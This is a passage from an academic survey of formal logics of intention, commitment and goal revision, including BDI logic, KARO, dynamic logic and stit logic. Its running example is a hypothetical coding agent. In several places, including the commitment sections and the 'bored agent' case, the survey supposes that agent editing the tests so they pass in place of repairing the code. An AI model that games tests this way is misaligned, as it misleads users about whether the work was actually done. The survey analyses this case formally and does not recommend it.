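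Linear time also had the awkward result that an agent certain of a server crash preferred the crash. Rao and Georgeff avoid this by letting some goal trees lie outside every belief tree. One goal tree without a crash is enough to stop the crash from being a goal. But if every goal tree lies within a belief tree, everything the agent believes inevitable is also inevitable in its goal trees. As with Sadek's weak realism, the agent avoids the unwanted goal only by including a possibility it has ruled out.

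### The candidate axioms

Rao and Georgeff propose eight axioms. In the table, α is an O-formula and e is an action the agent can perform in one step. The formula done(e) is true if the agent has just performed e, successfully or not, and does(e) is true if the agent will inevitably perform e next.

| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal α → Bel α | It believes that the options it has as goals exist. |
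| Intend α → Goal α | It intends only options that are among its goals. |
| Intend does(e) → does(e) | It attempts any one-step action that it intends to do next. |
| Intend p → Bel Intend p | It believes that it has the intentions it has. |
| Goal p → Bel Goal p | It believes that it has the goals it has. |
| Intend p → Goal Intend p | It has the goal of having its intentions. |
| done(e) → Bel done(e) | It notices which one-step action it has just performed. |
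| Intend p → inevitable F ¬Intend p | It gives up every intention eventually. |

The last axiom needs an exception for logical truths. Intend is a normal operator, so every agent always intends every logical truth, such as that the tests pass or do not pass. Rao and Georgeff suggest limiting the axiom to formulas about actions if agents are to keep maintenance goals indefinitely, but logical truths make some limit necessary even without such goals.

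The axiom about acting on intentions is also questionable. Meyer and colleagues find it too strict because an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends. It also implies that if the coding agent intends to repair next, does(*repair*) is true, so the actual tree has no branch on which the agent edits or waits. The agent must believe this too, because it believes all the axioms and believes that it has the intention. The agent described earlier, which intended to repair next but kept *edit* and *wait* in its belief tree, therefore can't obey all eight axioms.

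### Three kinds of commitment

The axioms so far let an agent change its intentions from one moment to the next. Rao and Georgeff treat persistence as a further matter and offer three rules for it. Writing J for Intend(inevitable F p), the rules are:

- Blind commitment: J → inevitable (J U Bel p)
- Single-minded commitment: J → inevitable (J U (Bel p ∨ ¬Bel optional F p))
- Open-minded commitment: J → inevitable (J U (Bel p ∨ ¬Goal optional F p))

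Here U allows the agent to keep the intention forever if the releasing condition never comes true.

Suppose the coding agent is blindly committed, intends *correct*, and then finds that it has no permission to change the faulty function. While it has this intention, the first two axioms require it to believe that a correct program is still an option, and it can drop the intention only if it comes to believe that the program is correct. So it will keep believing that it can repair the function. Rao and Georgeff describe such an agent as refusing any change of belief that conflicts with its commitments. If it must also give up the intention eventually, it will end up believing that the program is correct when it isn't.

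A single-minded agent drops the intention once it believes that repair is impossible. An open-minded agent does the same, because it cannot keep a goal that it no longer believes is possible. The two differ if repair remains possible but the user stops caring about correctness. The open-minded agent may then drop both the goal and the intention, while the single-minded agent must keep the intention.

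An agent that intends *pass* instead of *correct* will react differently to the missing permission. It can still make the tests pass, though only by tampering with them, so none of the three rules releases it from its intention. Whether stubbornness is dangerous or useful therefore depends on the agent's goal, which the commitment rules do not determine.

Rao and Georgeff used single-minded commitment in OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. Its sequencing agent set the order and time of each landing. It kept to that schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next aircraft could arrive on time. A change in the wind did not make it recompute the schedule if the aircraft could still meet their times.

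Given the axiom against endless deferral, a blindly committed agent will come to believe it has succeeded. If its beliefs are also always true, it will succeed. Rao and Georgeff admit that this theorem is less useful than it looks, because the proof never assumes that the agent acts on its intentions. Singh's example of Kohl on Mount Everest exposed a similar gap in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Rao and Georgeff therefore also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has achieved its goal if it does only what it intends and keeps its belief in eventual success as it acts.

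### The Little Nell problem

In 1982 the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a case in which an agent gives up an intention because it expects to succeed. Little Nell is tied to a railway track, and a train is coming. Dudley sees that he has time to untie her and forms the intention to do so. He is confident in his plans, so he now believes Nell will be safe. But he sees no point in intending something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train hits her.

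Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, defends properly stated versions of both ideas that lead Dudley astray. The first is that agents need to believe they will succeed to plan further. Someone who intends to spend August in London must believe she will be there before she can plan an evening at the Globe. The second is that agents rightly drop intentions that have become unnecessary. For example, Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend but changes his mind when a friend says she will bring some.

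In linear time, Dudley has two possible futures. In one he rescues Nell, and in the other he cooks breakfast and she dies. Once he is sure that he will rescue her, only the first remains in his belief set, so he believes F *safe*. A rule that released agents from any goal they expected to come true would release him at once. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals have no such rule, so Dudley goes to the track, but Alex may also have to go to the shop. Thomason complains that these agents are too resolute. He overlooks the escape clause, but someone would still have to write a clause that releases Alex and not Dudley.

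In branching time, the rescue and the breakfast are two branches of one tree. Dudley's intention tree contains only the rescue. Without the axiom about acting on intentions, his belief tree can contain both branches. With the axiom, he must believe that he will set off for the track, but his belief tree can still include a branch on which he fails to untie Nell. Either way, he intends inevitable F *safe* and believes only optional F *safe*, so he has no reason to think his intention unnecessary. Rao and Georgeff add that he can work out that he will save her if he does only what he intends and his beliefs turn out to be true, and that he may fail otherwise.

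This solution has two problems. First, the logic can express that Dudley can save Nell or that he inevitably will, but not that he *expects* to, and the traveller to London needs such an expectation. Second, the solution does not release Alex, because his friend forgets the beer on some branch. Thomason makes the second objection to an earlier branching solution by Andrew Haas, in which Dudley acts because Nell *might* die.

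Thomason's own rule is that an agent should abandon an intention if it believes the goal would come about even if it acted on *no* plan to achieve it. Considering only what would happen without the present plan is not enough. If Dudley had two routes to the track and would take the second if he didn't take the first, Nell would be safe without the first plan, but he should not drop his intention to save her for that reason. A coding agent that intends *pass* is in the same position if it plans to repair and would otherwise edit. If it did neither, the tests would fail, so under Thomason's rule the agent keeps its intention.

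A program could approximate this rule by storing the reasons for its beliefs and checking whether its belief in success depends on its own planned actions. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) builds a similar distinction into its logic. An agent's strong beliefs do not depend on its intentions, while its weak beliefs also include whatever follows from combining the strong beliefs with its intentions. Dudley strongly believes that he can save Nell and weakly believes that he will. He can use the weak belief to plan the rest of his day, but only a strong belief that she will be safe should make him stay at home. If Alex trusts his friend, his belief about the beer is strong in this sense.

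Thomason leaves open a case in which Dudley and a colleague each promise to rescue Nell if the other doesn't. If each relies on the other's promise, neither goes. If each foresees this, both go. What each should do depends on what the other intends.

### Intentions as strategies

Logics of games represent this kind of dependence. *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2005) extends alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a branching-time logic for several agents. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the group A has a strategy that guarantees ψ whatever the other agents do. The paper adds names for strategies and a relation that marks which actions each agent may intend at each state. In the extended logic, a strategy specifies one or more available actions for every state, and agents do only what they intend.

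The new operator, (str_a σ)p, means that p would be true if agent a intended to follow strategy σ. To evaluate it, one replaces a's marks with those that σ specifies and checks p in the revised model. The unmarked actions remain in the model, so a coding agent that intends to repair can still edit instead, which Rao and Georgeff's axiom rules out. An agent can also change its mind, because a new strategy replaces the old marks.

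Jamroga and colleagues then define a goal by the outcomes of what the agents intend to do:

Goal_A ψ = (str_others *any*)⟨⟨⟩⟩ψ ∧ ¬(str_all *any*)⟨⟨⟩⟩ψ

The strategy *any* permits every available action, and ⟨⟨⟩⟩ψ means that ψ is true on every path consistent with the agents' intentions. A group therefore has ψ as a goal if its intended strategy guarantees ψ whatever the others do, and ψ would not be guaranteed if every agent, including the group's members, could take any available action.

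If the coding agent's strategy at s0 is to repair, its goals include F *pass*, F *correct* and F *slow*. If its strategy permits both repairing and editing, only F *pass* remains. This matches the goal set {s1, s2} but improves on the plain goal operator, under which the agent also intended that the program be correct if and only if it is slow. That is no longer a goal, because it is true on every path in the model.

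The definition still makes slowness a goal of any agent that intends to repair. In a similar example from Jamroga and colleagues, a rocket is in London without fuel, and only one agent can refuel it. If that agent intends always to do nothing, the definition gives it the goal that the rocket stay in London forever, although the agent may just be lazy. They call the definition preliminary and concede that it does not fully deal with unwelcome but inevitable consequences.

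The logic does not assume that the intended strategies are sensible. An observer can suppose that an agent follows a certain strategy and compute the consequences. This takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. Jamroga and colleagues define rationality separately, using Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Since their games can go on forever, payoffs depend on whole paths, for instance on whether an agent eventually reaches a good state or stays in one throughout.

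### Can intention be reduced?

Reducing intention to belief and preference, as Cohen and Levesque do, lets an interpreter test a claim about an agent's intention by examining what the agent believes, what it prefers and how long the preference lasts. Rao and Georgeff give Goal and Intend the same kind of truth clause, so only the axioms distinguish the two. A critic could fairly ask what makes one set of trees the agent's intentions and another merely its goals.

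Rao and Georgeff argue that intention plays a role that neither belief nor desire plays. Like Bratman and colleagues, they start from an agent that doesn't have time to deliberate afresh at every step. The agent therefore has to store its latest decision, which they call its intention. Someone who wants to reduce intention to belief and desire could agree that the agent must store something, but reply that a persistent goal, which is a lasting preference, would be enough.

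Rao and Georgeff also argue that a separate operator allows many types of agent, because commitment is no longer part of what intention means. Cohen and Levesque's definition has some of the same flexibility because it includes an escape clause. Rao and Georgeff match Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and the agent with an escape clause to an open-minded agent.

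Neither logic did better on every test. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff concede that their first logic captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis, which holds that an agent's intentions must be consistent with its beliefs but that the agent need not believe it will succeed. They say that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis faithfully but does not solve all the side-effect problems. Rao and Georgeff then combine ideas from both approaches, in linear as well as branching time. By 1995 they described twelve possible systems and left the choice to the designer. These results depend on how the accessibility relations are related to one another, so they don't show whether intention is reducible.

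The strongest reason for keeping intention separate is the case of an agent that gives up partway. Suppose the coding agent sets out to produce a correct program, gets bored halfway through the repair and edits the tests instead. It still believes it could finish the repair, and no escape clause covers boredom. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, it never intended a correct program, because its goal did not persist. Rao and Georgeff can say that it had the intention and then broke its commitment, which seems the better description. A defender of reduction will ask how anyone could tell this agent from one that never had the intention. That is a fair question about evidence, but a later change of mind is a poor reason to deny that the agent had the intention earlier.

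## Goals tied to actions: dynamic logic and changing commitments

Particular actions play only a small part in the logics described so far. In Meyer and colleagues' version of Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that intends *pass* must believe that some action of its own will make the tests pass, but it doesn't matter which. The user, however, cares whether the agent finishes a repair or abandons it halfway and edits the tests. Propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a logic for reasoning about computer programs, has a separate operator for each action. The KARO framework, which researchers in Utrecht developed in the 1990s, uses these operators to define goals and intentions.

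### Programs and what they guarantee

The formula [a]p means that p is true after every execution of action a, and ⟨a⟩p means that p is true after at least one. Either operator can define the other, since ⟨a⟩p is equivalent to ¬[a]¬p. In the test-suite model, [*repair*]*correct* and [*edit*]¬*correct* are both true at s0. The model no longer needs the three starting states that linear time required, because ⟨a⟩p describes what the agent could do, while Happ(a, p) describes what it is about to do.

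At s0 every action has exactly one outcome, so [a]p and ⟨a⟩p have the same truth value. They differ at s1, where the model contains no further actions. Because *edit* has no executions there, [*edit*]p is vacuously true for every p, even a contradiction, and ⟨*edit*⟩p is false for every p. The formula ⟨a⟩⊤ therefore means that the agent has the chance to do a.

PDL builds complex programs from simple ones in four ways, each with an axiom that breaks the complex program down again.

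| Program | How it runs | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| a ; b | a, then b | [a ; b]p ↔ [a][b]p |
| a ∪ b | either a or b | [a ∪ b]p ↔ ([a]p ∧ [b]p) |
| q? | continues if q is true and otherwise fails | [q?]p ↔ (q → p) |
| a∗ | a, any finite number of times, including none | [a∗]p ↔ (p ∧ [a][a∗]p) |

Repetition also needs an induction axiom, (p ∧ [a∗](p → [a]p)) → [a∗]p. If p is true now, and no repetition of a turns p from true to false, then p is true after any number of repetitions. Familiar programming commands are combinations of these four. "If q then a else b" is (q? ; a) ∪ (¬q? ; b), and "while q do a" is (q? ; a)∗ ; ¬q?.

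Suppose a user tells the coding agent to repair or edit, as it likes. This instruction guarantees passing tests, because [*repair* ∪ *edit*]*pass* is true at s0. It allows a correct program but doesn't guarantee one, because ⟨*repair* ∪ *edit*⟩*correct* is true and [*repair* ∪ *edit*]*correct* is false. The program "while ¬*pass* do *wait*" never finishes, because waiting once takes the agent to s3, where the tests still fail and no action is available. The formula [while ¬*pass* do *wait*]*correct* is therefore true, so this useless program would satisfy a specification that uses only the [a] operator.

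### From actions to goals

PDL describes what actions do and leaves out what anyone wants. KARO, whose name stands for knowledge, ability, result and opportunity, adds three operators. K p means that the agent knows p, D p means that p is true at every state the agent desires, and A a means that the agent is able to do a. Meyer and colleagues define the other notions from these:

- The agent has the *opportunity* to do a if ⟨a⟩⊤ is true.
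- Doing a with result p is a *practical possibility* if A a ∧ ⟨a⟩p is true.
- Can(a, p) is true if the agent knows that doing a with result p is a practical possibility.
- A sentence p is *realisable* if some finite sequence of basic actions with result p is a practical possibility.
- Goal p is true if p is false now, desired and realisable.
- I(a, p), a *possible intention* to do a with result p, is true if Can(a, p) is true and the agent knows that p is one of its goals.

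An agent can have the ability to act without the opportunity, or the reverse. For example, a coding agent may have the skill to repair a function but lack permission to change it. We assume that at s0 the agent has the skill and permission for all three actions, and that s1 is the only state it desires.

We can check whether I(*edit*, *pass*) is true by applying the definitions in order. The tests fail at s0. They pass at s1, so the agent desires *pass*. Editing leads to s2, where the tests also pass, so *pass* is realisable and editing is one way to realise it. The agent knows all this, so I(*edit*, *pass*) is true. The other cases work the same way.

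| p | Goal p | I(*repair*, p) | I(*edit*, p) | I(*wait*, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pass* | true | true | true | false |
| *correct* | true | true | false | false |
| *slow* | true | true | false | false |
| *pass* ∧ *correct* | true | true | false | false |
| *pass* ∨ ¬*pass* | false | false | false | false |

The last row improves on the plain goal operator and matches Cohen and Levesque's achievement goals, which also exclude logical truths. The row for *slow* is no improvement, because the agent still has a possible intention to make the program slow by repairing it.

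The most surprising entry is I(*edit*, *pass*), because editing leads to a state that the agent does not desire. The entry holds since the definition compares the action with one goal at a time, and editing achieves *pass*. An observer can therefore infer less from the agent's actions. With the plain goal operator, someone who saw the agent edit the tests could conclude that its goal set was not {s1}. In KARO, an agent that desires only s1 may still have a possible intention to edit.

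One way to block this is to change what the agent is able to do. Van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek, in *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, count moral capacities among an agent's abilities, along with mental and physical powers. A designer could therefore describe an agent that would never tamper with tests as unable to edit them, which would make I(*edit*, *pass*) false. But the designer would have to know in advance that the agent would never tamper with them.

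### How sure the agent has to be

The definition of Can requires knowledge, which a working coding agent seldom has. If the agent is fairly confident but not certain that a repair will succeed, Can(*repair*, *correct*) is false, and so is I(*repair*, *correct*). This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that an agent can intend to do something and still fail.

*Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (Logan, 2026) adds degrees of confidence to PDL. In Logan's example, an agent named Anne is checking two programs. She is 60% certain that the first makes B true whenever A is true, and 60% certain that the second makes D true whenever C is true. A combined program can run the first if A is true and the second if C is true. According to Logan, with no further information, Anne should be no more than 20% certain that the combined program will make B ∨ D true. In the worst case, her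 40% chances of being wrong about each program do not overlap, which leaves a 20% chance that she is right about both.

Logan's logic has no operator for desires or goals, so it cannot express a goal attribution. It could provide a weaker substitute for Can, such as Pr(⟨*repair*⟩*correct*) ≥ 0.9, where Pr is the agent's degree of confidence. However, dynamic operators can occur only inside Pr, so the language cannot express "after running the tests, the agent is 90% confident that the program is correct". Running tests is how a coding agent would normally come to trust its own repair.

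### Selecting goals

Meyer and colleagues simplify KARO by treating every unfulfilled, realisable desire as a goal. In the original framework, the agent must also have selected the desire. Van Linder and colleagues model selection as an action. An agent has the opportunity to select any of its wishes (their term for desires), but it is able to select only those that are unfulfilled and realisable. The model records the selected wishes as a list of sentences.

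Selection removes both unwelcome entries from the table. If the agent selects only *correct*, then *correct* is its only goal. I(*repair*, *correct*) is still true, but I(*repair*, *slow*) and I(*edit*, *pass*) are false. If the agent also selects *pass*, perhaps because the user asked for passing tests, I(*edit*, *pass*) becomes true again.

The drawback is that almost nothing follows from a goal. Van Linder and colleagues list seven principles that an attitude operator might obey, among them closure under logical entailment, closure under logical equivalence, and agglomeration. Goals obey only consistency, which is the one principle that wishes do not obey. Some of these failures are welcome, since a person may like peanut butter sandwiches and Camembert sandwiches without wanting both fillings in one sandwich. But an agent can also have *pass* ∧ *correct* as a goal without having *correct*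 ∧ *pass* as one, if only the first is on its list. Van Linder and colleagues consider closure under logical equivalence fairly harmless and perhaps desirable.

The surviving principle is also weak, because it only rules out having both p and ¬p as goals. That is already impossible, since a goal must be false now and one of the two is always true. The principle allows two goals that the agent could achieve separately but not together. Van Linder and colleagues choose not to require joint achievability, although they note that a designer could easily add it. Bratman's theory requires this stronger kind of consistency.

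### Committing to an action

I(a, p) expresses only a *possible* intention, because an agent can have several of them and act on none. Commitment turns a possible intention into an actual one. The model gives each agent an agenda, which is a list of actions, and Com(a) means that the agent is committed to a. When I(a, p) and Com(a) are both true, Meyer and colleagues say the agent has a "true intention".

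Van Linder and colleagues base the step from goals to commitments on a pattern of reasoning from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In his version, someone who intends p and thinks p will not come about *unless* he does a therefore intends to do a. In KARO, an agent that knows that p is one of its goals and that doing a *would* achieve p has the opportunity to commit to a.

In the test-suite model, von Wright's pattern yields *repair* for an agent that intends *correct*, because no other action produces a correct program. It yields no action for an agent that intends only *pass*, because neither *repair* nor *edit* is necessary. KARO allows the second agent to commit to either action. This seems right for an agent that must act, but the definitions don't determine which action it will choose.

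They also don't settle why the agent acts, because an agenda contains actions without purposes. Suppose the agent desires only s1 and commits to *repair*. On Meyer and colleagues' definitions, it then has a true intention to make the tests pass, to make the program correct and to make it slow, all by the same repair. The agenda doesn't show which of these the agent was after. Selection can narrow the list of goals, but if the agent has selected both *pass* and *correct*, the agenda still doesn't show whether it would have repaired the function for the sake of the tests alone.

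### Commitments that last

An ordinary action takes the agent from one state to another. Committing changes the agent itself, so KARO interprets actions as steps between pairs, each consisting of a model and a state in that model. *Repair* changes the state. Commit(*repair*) leaves the program and the tests alone and puts *repair* on the agenda. Three conditions govern these changes:

1. The agent can commit to a only if I(a, p) is true for some p.
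2. An agent that is committed to a has the *opportunity* to uncommit.
3. It has the *ability* to uncommit only if I(a, p) is false for every p.

The third condition makes commitments last. Suppose the coding agent commits to *repair* and then finds that it no longer has permission to change the function. It now knows it has no opportunity to repair, so Can(*repair*, p) is false for every p, and therefore so is I(*repair*, p). This means the agent is able to uncommit. It is also able to uncommit if somebody else fixes the function first, provided that *repair* then no longer serves any of its goals.

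In KARO, whether an agent is free to give up a commitment depends only on its present knowledge, desires and options, whereas in Cohen and Levesque's theory, whether an agent has a persistent goal today can depend on what it will prefer next year. Meyer and colleagues argue that KARO's approach makes persistence easier to compute. They point to the agent programming language GOAL, which Koen Hindriks and colleagues found to match Cohen and Levesque's logic almost perfectly, except that GOAL could not express persistence.

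An agent committed to the program a ; b is committed to a, and knows that after doing a it will be committed to b. An agent committed to "while ¬*pass* do a" that knows the tests still fail is committed to doing a again. This partly meets the demand that an agent try again after a failed attempt. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will try, because dynamic operators only describe what would happen if the agent acted.

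The condition on uncommitting is also very strict. Suppose an agent that desires only s1 commits to *edit*. Until it edits the tests, I(*edit*, *pass*) remains true, so it is unable to uncommit. Van Linder and colleagues also let an agent make a commitment only when it has no other, since it is unclear in what order an agent would carry out two commitments. The agent therefore cannot switch to *repair*, even though repairing is the only way to reach the state it desires. Bratman and colleagues gave their robot Rosie an override for such cases, but KARO has none. KARO also cannot describe the bored agent that abandons a repair it could still finish, because that agent would be unable to uncommit.

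### Revising intentions

In KARO, an agent changes its commitments by performing an action. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge proposed a theory of intention revision in 2007 that starts instead from what the agent observes. As Meyer and colleagues describe it, the formula [Ω]p means that p must be true after the agent has updated on the observations Ω. If Ω is the news that the agent has lost its permission, a single operator covers the change in both its beliefs and its commitments. A KARO agent would first revise its beliefs and then have to uncommit as a separate step, which it might never take.

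The theory also represents beliefs, desires and intentions as sets of sentences, with no underlying accessibility relations. Such a set can contain *correct* without containing *slow*, as can a KARO agent's list of selected goals. In 2010, Hans van Ditmarsch, Tiago de Lima and Lorini instead defined intention in terms of time, belief and choice, and modelled a change of intention as a change in the truth values of atoms at particular times.

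### Goals that wait their turn

An agent that deletes a goal whenever it meets an obstacle will have forgotten the goal by the time the obstacle disappears. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, avoid this by keeping blocked goals on file. They rank the agent's goals, starting with level 0 as the most important, and allow the goals to conflict. The agent's *chosen* goals, which are their counterpart of intentions, come from working down the ranking:

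1. Start with every course of events that the agent considers possible.
2. Keep only those that satisfy the goal at level 0. If none do, ignore that goal for now.
3. Do the same with the goal at each lower level, using the courses of events that are left.

An ignored goal becomes inactive but keeps its place in the order of priority. In one example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order, and knows that a PhD is incompatible with either of the others. At first it chooses to be rich and happy. Then it goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich, so the PhD becomes active and being happy becomes inactive.

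The test-suite model gives a similar result. Suppose the agent's goals are, in order of priority, that the program never become slow, that it be correct, and that the tests pass. The first goal rules out *repair*. The second would rule out everything that is left, so the agent ignores it, and the third leaves only *edit*. If the user now says that speed doesn't matter, and the agent drops the first goal before it has acted, the second goal becomes active without anyone restating it and leaves only *repair*. If correctness had ranked above speed from the start, the agent would have chosen *repair* at once.

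Khan and Lespérance do not allow ties in the ranking. They object that in an earlier system with ties, an agent's chosen goals could change after an unrelated action, merely because the tie was resolved differently.

Chosen goals include everything true in all the remaining courses of events, so an agent that chooses *repair* also has slowness as a chosen goal. To avoid this, Khan and Lespérance define *primary* chosen goals, which must follow from the goal at a single active level. They say that an agent can then have the primary goal of getting its teeth fixed without having pain as a primary goal, even if it knows that getting them fixed always hurts. But this works only if the model contains a painless course of events that the agent has ruled out. In the test-suite model, no correct program is fast, so slowness follows from correctness even at a single level. Sadek's weak realism needed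 the same kind of extra possibility.

Their suggestion for subgoals is more successful. If an agent adopts a goal q as a means to p, it can store the conjunction q ∧ p. Dropping p removes every stored goal that implies p, including q ∧ p. A traveller who cancels a trip to Paris would therefore also drop the goal of going there by train. Cohen and Levesque's definitions do not include this connection.

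The system makes goals too easy to displace, because the agent recalculates its chosen goals after every action. In the PhD example, the agent stops pursuing happiness even though it has not achieved it, found it impossible, or decided to drop it. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that chosen goals are less persistent than Bratman's intentions, and that the constant recalculation arguably wastes resources. They would like the agent to reconsider only under specific conditions. Such an agent would lie between theirs, which always reconsiders, and the KARO agent, which cannot reconsider as long as its commitment still serves a goal.

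### A version with a proof system

The account of KARO so far covers only truth in models. Proving that an agent will behave in a certain way also requires axioms and rules, and ideally a procedure that always settles whether a formula is valid. In *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes*, Schmidt and Tishkovsky point out that nobody knew whether full KARO could have such a system. They propose a smaller related logic, agent dynamic logic, which combines PDL with operators for knowledge, wishes, ability and commitment.

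The logic's axioms are complete, meaning that every valid formula is provable. Any formula that is true in some model is also true in a finite model, whose size has a known upper limit. The logic is therefore decidable, because a program could in principle check every model up to that limit. The limit grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula, so this method is impractical.

To get these results, Schmidt and Tishkovsky leave out KARO's operators for goals, selection and realisability, and suggest treating wishes as a first approximation to goals. They say that goals and selection could be added later, but that realisability is harder because it refers to *some* sequence of actions without naming the actions. For an agent with a fixed, finite set of actions, this loss is smaller than it seems. Let e be the program

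((A *repair*)? ; *repair*) ∪ ((A *edit*)? ; *edit*) ∪ ((A *wait*)? ; *wait*)

This program performs any one action the agent is able to do. The formula ⟨e∗⟩p is true if some sequence of such actions leads to p, which is what realisability requires. If W p means that the agent wishes for p, the formula ¬p ∧ W p ∧ ⟨e∗⟩p expresses Meyer and colleagues' version of a goal. This formula does not capture selection, so *slow* is still a goal whenever *correct* is.

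The treatment of commitment loses more, because two of the axioms make every agent always able to commit to any action and to uncommit from it. This removes KARO's explanation of persistence, which is that an agent is unable to give up a commitment that still serves a goal. Also, no axiom requires commit(*repair*) to leave the program and the tests unchanged.

Under another axiom, an agent is committed to a ∪ b exactly when it is committed to a or committed to b. A coding agent that has decided to make the tests pass, but has not decided between *repair* and *edit*, is committed to neither action. The axiom therefore rules out a commitment to *repair* ∪ *edit*, although on Bratman's account such a commitment is an ordinary partial plan.

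## Seeing to it that, and trying to

Stit logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", starts with what an agent's choice brings about and addresses what the agent intends only afterwards. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in 1988 that every sentence about someone doing something can be paraphrased as "the agent sees to it that p". As Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) explain in *Action theories*, this identifies an action with its result. For example, "the agent repaired the function" becomes "the agent saw to it that the function was repaired". The paraphrase leaves out the means, which a program operator such as [*repair*] names.

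It makes sense to start here because, if the program was going to be slow whatever the coding agent did, nobody needs to ask whether the agent slowed it down on purpose.

### Moments, histories and choice cells

Time in stit logic is a branching tree of moments, and a history is a complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories that pass through it into groups called choice cells. The agent's choice selects one cell, and the actual future is one of the histories in it. Truth depends on a moment and a history together, because what the agent is doing now differs from one history to another. The basic operators are:

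- X p: p is true at the next moment of this history.
- □p: p is true on every history through this moment, so p is settled whatever anyone does.
- [cstit]p: p is true at this moment on every history in the agent's current choice cell.

The third is the Chellas stit, after the philosopher Brian Chellas. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, give a plain account of it: the agent's action rules out every possibility in which p is false. An action trivially does this if there are no such possibilities, so □p implies [cstit]p, and everyone sees to it that two and two make four. John Horty and Belnap's deliberative stit removes these cases by requiring that p could have been false:

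[dstit]p = [cstit]p ∧ ¬□p

In the test-suite model, three histories pass through s0, one for each action, and each forms its own choice cell. If the agent repairs, X *slow* is true on the only history in that cell, so [cstit]X *slow* is true. X *slow* is false on the history where the agent waits, so [dstit]X *slow* is also true. By choosing *repair*, the agent sees to it that the program will be slow. The table applies the deliberative stit to each choice.

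| Result at the next moment | *repair* | *edit* | *wait* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pass* | sees to it | sees to it | no |
| *correct* | sees to it | no | no |
| *slow* | sees to it | no | no |
| ¬*correct* | no | sees to it | sees to it |
| *correct* ↔ *slow* | no | no | no |

Every entry in the last row is false because the equivalence holds whatever the agent does. Jamroga and colleagues' definition of a goal has the same form as the deliberative stit, so it gave the same results for an agent that intends to repair.

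The row for *slow* is correct about results, since the agent slowed the program down and could have avoided doing so. But the stit model contains only a tree and a division into cells, which are the same whether the agent wanted the slowness or regrets it, so the model does not represent the agent's aims.

An agent refrains from seeing to it that p if it sees to it that it does not see to it that p. By this definition, a coding agent that waits refrains from producing a correct program, and so does one that edits the tests. Another variant, the achievement stit, relates a result to an earlier choice, which makes it the natural operator for someone reading a log afterwards. At s1 the agent has achieved *slow*, because its choice at s0 guaranteed that the program would be slow by s1, and another choice would have led to a program that is not slow.

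### When there are other agents

With several agents, stit logic assumes independence, meaning that any choice open to one agent is compatible with any choice open to another. Herzig and colleagues question this assumption with the example of two people at a door too narrow for both to enter at once. Each can enter if the other does nothing, but they can't both enter. They can both *try* to enter, so independence suits choices or attempts better than completed actions. The rival logic of "bringing it about that" does not assume independence.

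Independence also has the odd consequence that one agent can see to it that another sees to it that p only if p is already settled. A user therefore cannot, at a single moment, see to it that the coding agent sees to a repair. For the user's instruction to make a difference, the agent must choose at a later moment.

### Knowing and intending what one does

One way to represent the agent's mental state is to put an attitude operator in front of the stit operator. Meyer and colleagues express "the agent knowingly sees to it that p" as K[xstit]p, where [xstit] is a version of stit whose results take effect at the next moment. They assume that no agent can know what others are choosing at the same time, except where the result is settled. An agent whose repair works only if another program cooperates may therefore see to it that the program it repairs is correct without knowingly doing so.

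Jan Broersen extended this approach to intention. His *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) is motivated by the law, which distinguishes degrees of intent. American criminal law has five, according to one textbook. Broersen separates what an agent's choice objectively brings about from what the agent brings about knowingly and what it brings about intentionally. An agent can then bring about a side effect knowingly but not intentionally. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) also has separate operators for agency, knowledge and intention, and for what an agent ought to do.

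For the coding agent that repairs, the three levels give three questions about slowness:

1. Is [xstit]*slow* true? Yes, because every history in its choice cell leads to a slow program.
2. Is K[xstit]*slow* true? Yes, because the agent knows what each action does.
3. Is I[xstit]*slow* true? That depends on the truth clause for I.

Applied to histories, the plain goal-set clause again counts *slow* as a goal along with *correct*. The stit operator allows a distinction between knowing and intending, but the intention operator still has to define it.

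Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing use a weaker operator. In their models, each agent has a list of the sets of possibilities it intends, and it intends p if the set where p is true is on the list. Any two sets on the list must overlap, so an agent can't intend both p and ¬p. Meyer and colleagues point out that three intentions can still conflict. A coding agent could intend that the tests pass, that the program not be slow, and that the tests pass only if the program is correct. It can satisfy any two by editing, waiting or repairing, but no action satisfies all three. The weaker operator doesn't separate *correct* from *slow* either, since the two have the same set.

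In *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues tie intention to named actions instead. In their logic, an agent performs an action only if it performs that action in every world compatible with its goals, so nothing it does is an accident. An agent that repairs must have wanted to repair, but since all repairs in the test-suite model have the same results, the condition doesn't show which result the agent wanted.

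### From intention to attempt to action

In stit logic, a choice always brings about what its cell guarantees. But a coding agent may choose to repair a function and find the file locked. Lorini and Herzig's 2008 logic of intention and attempt deals with such failures by placing an attempt between the intention and the action. Herzig and colleagues give its central principle as "can and attempts implies does". Stit logic has something close to the converse, that an agent can do whatever it does.

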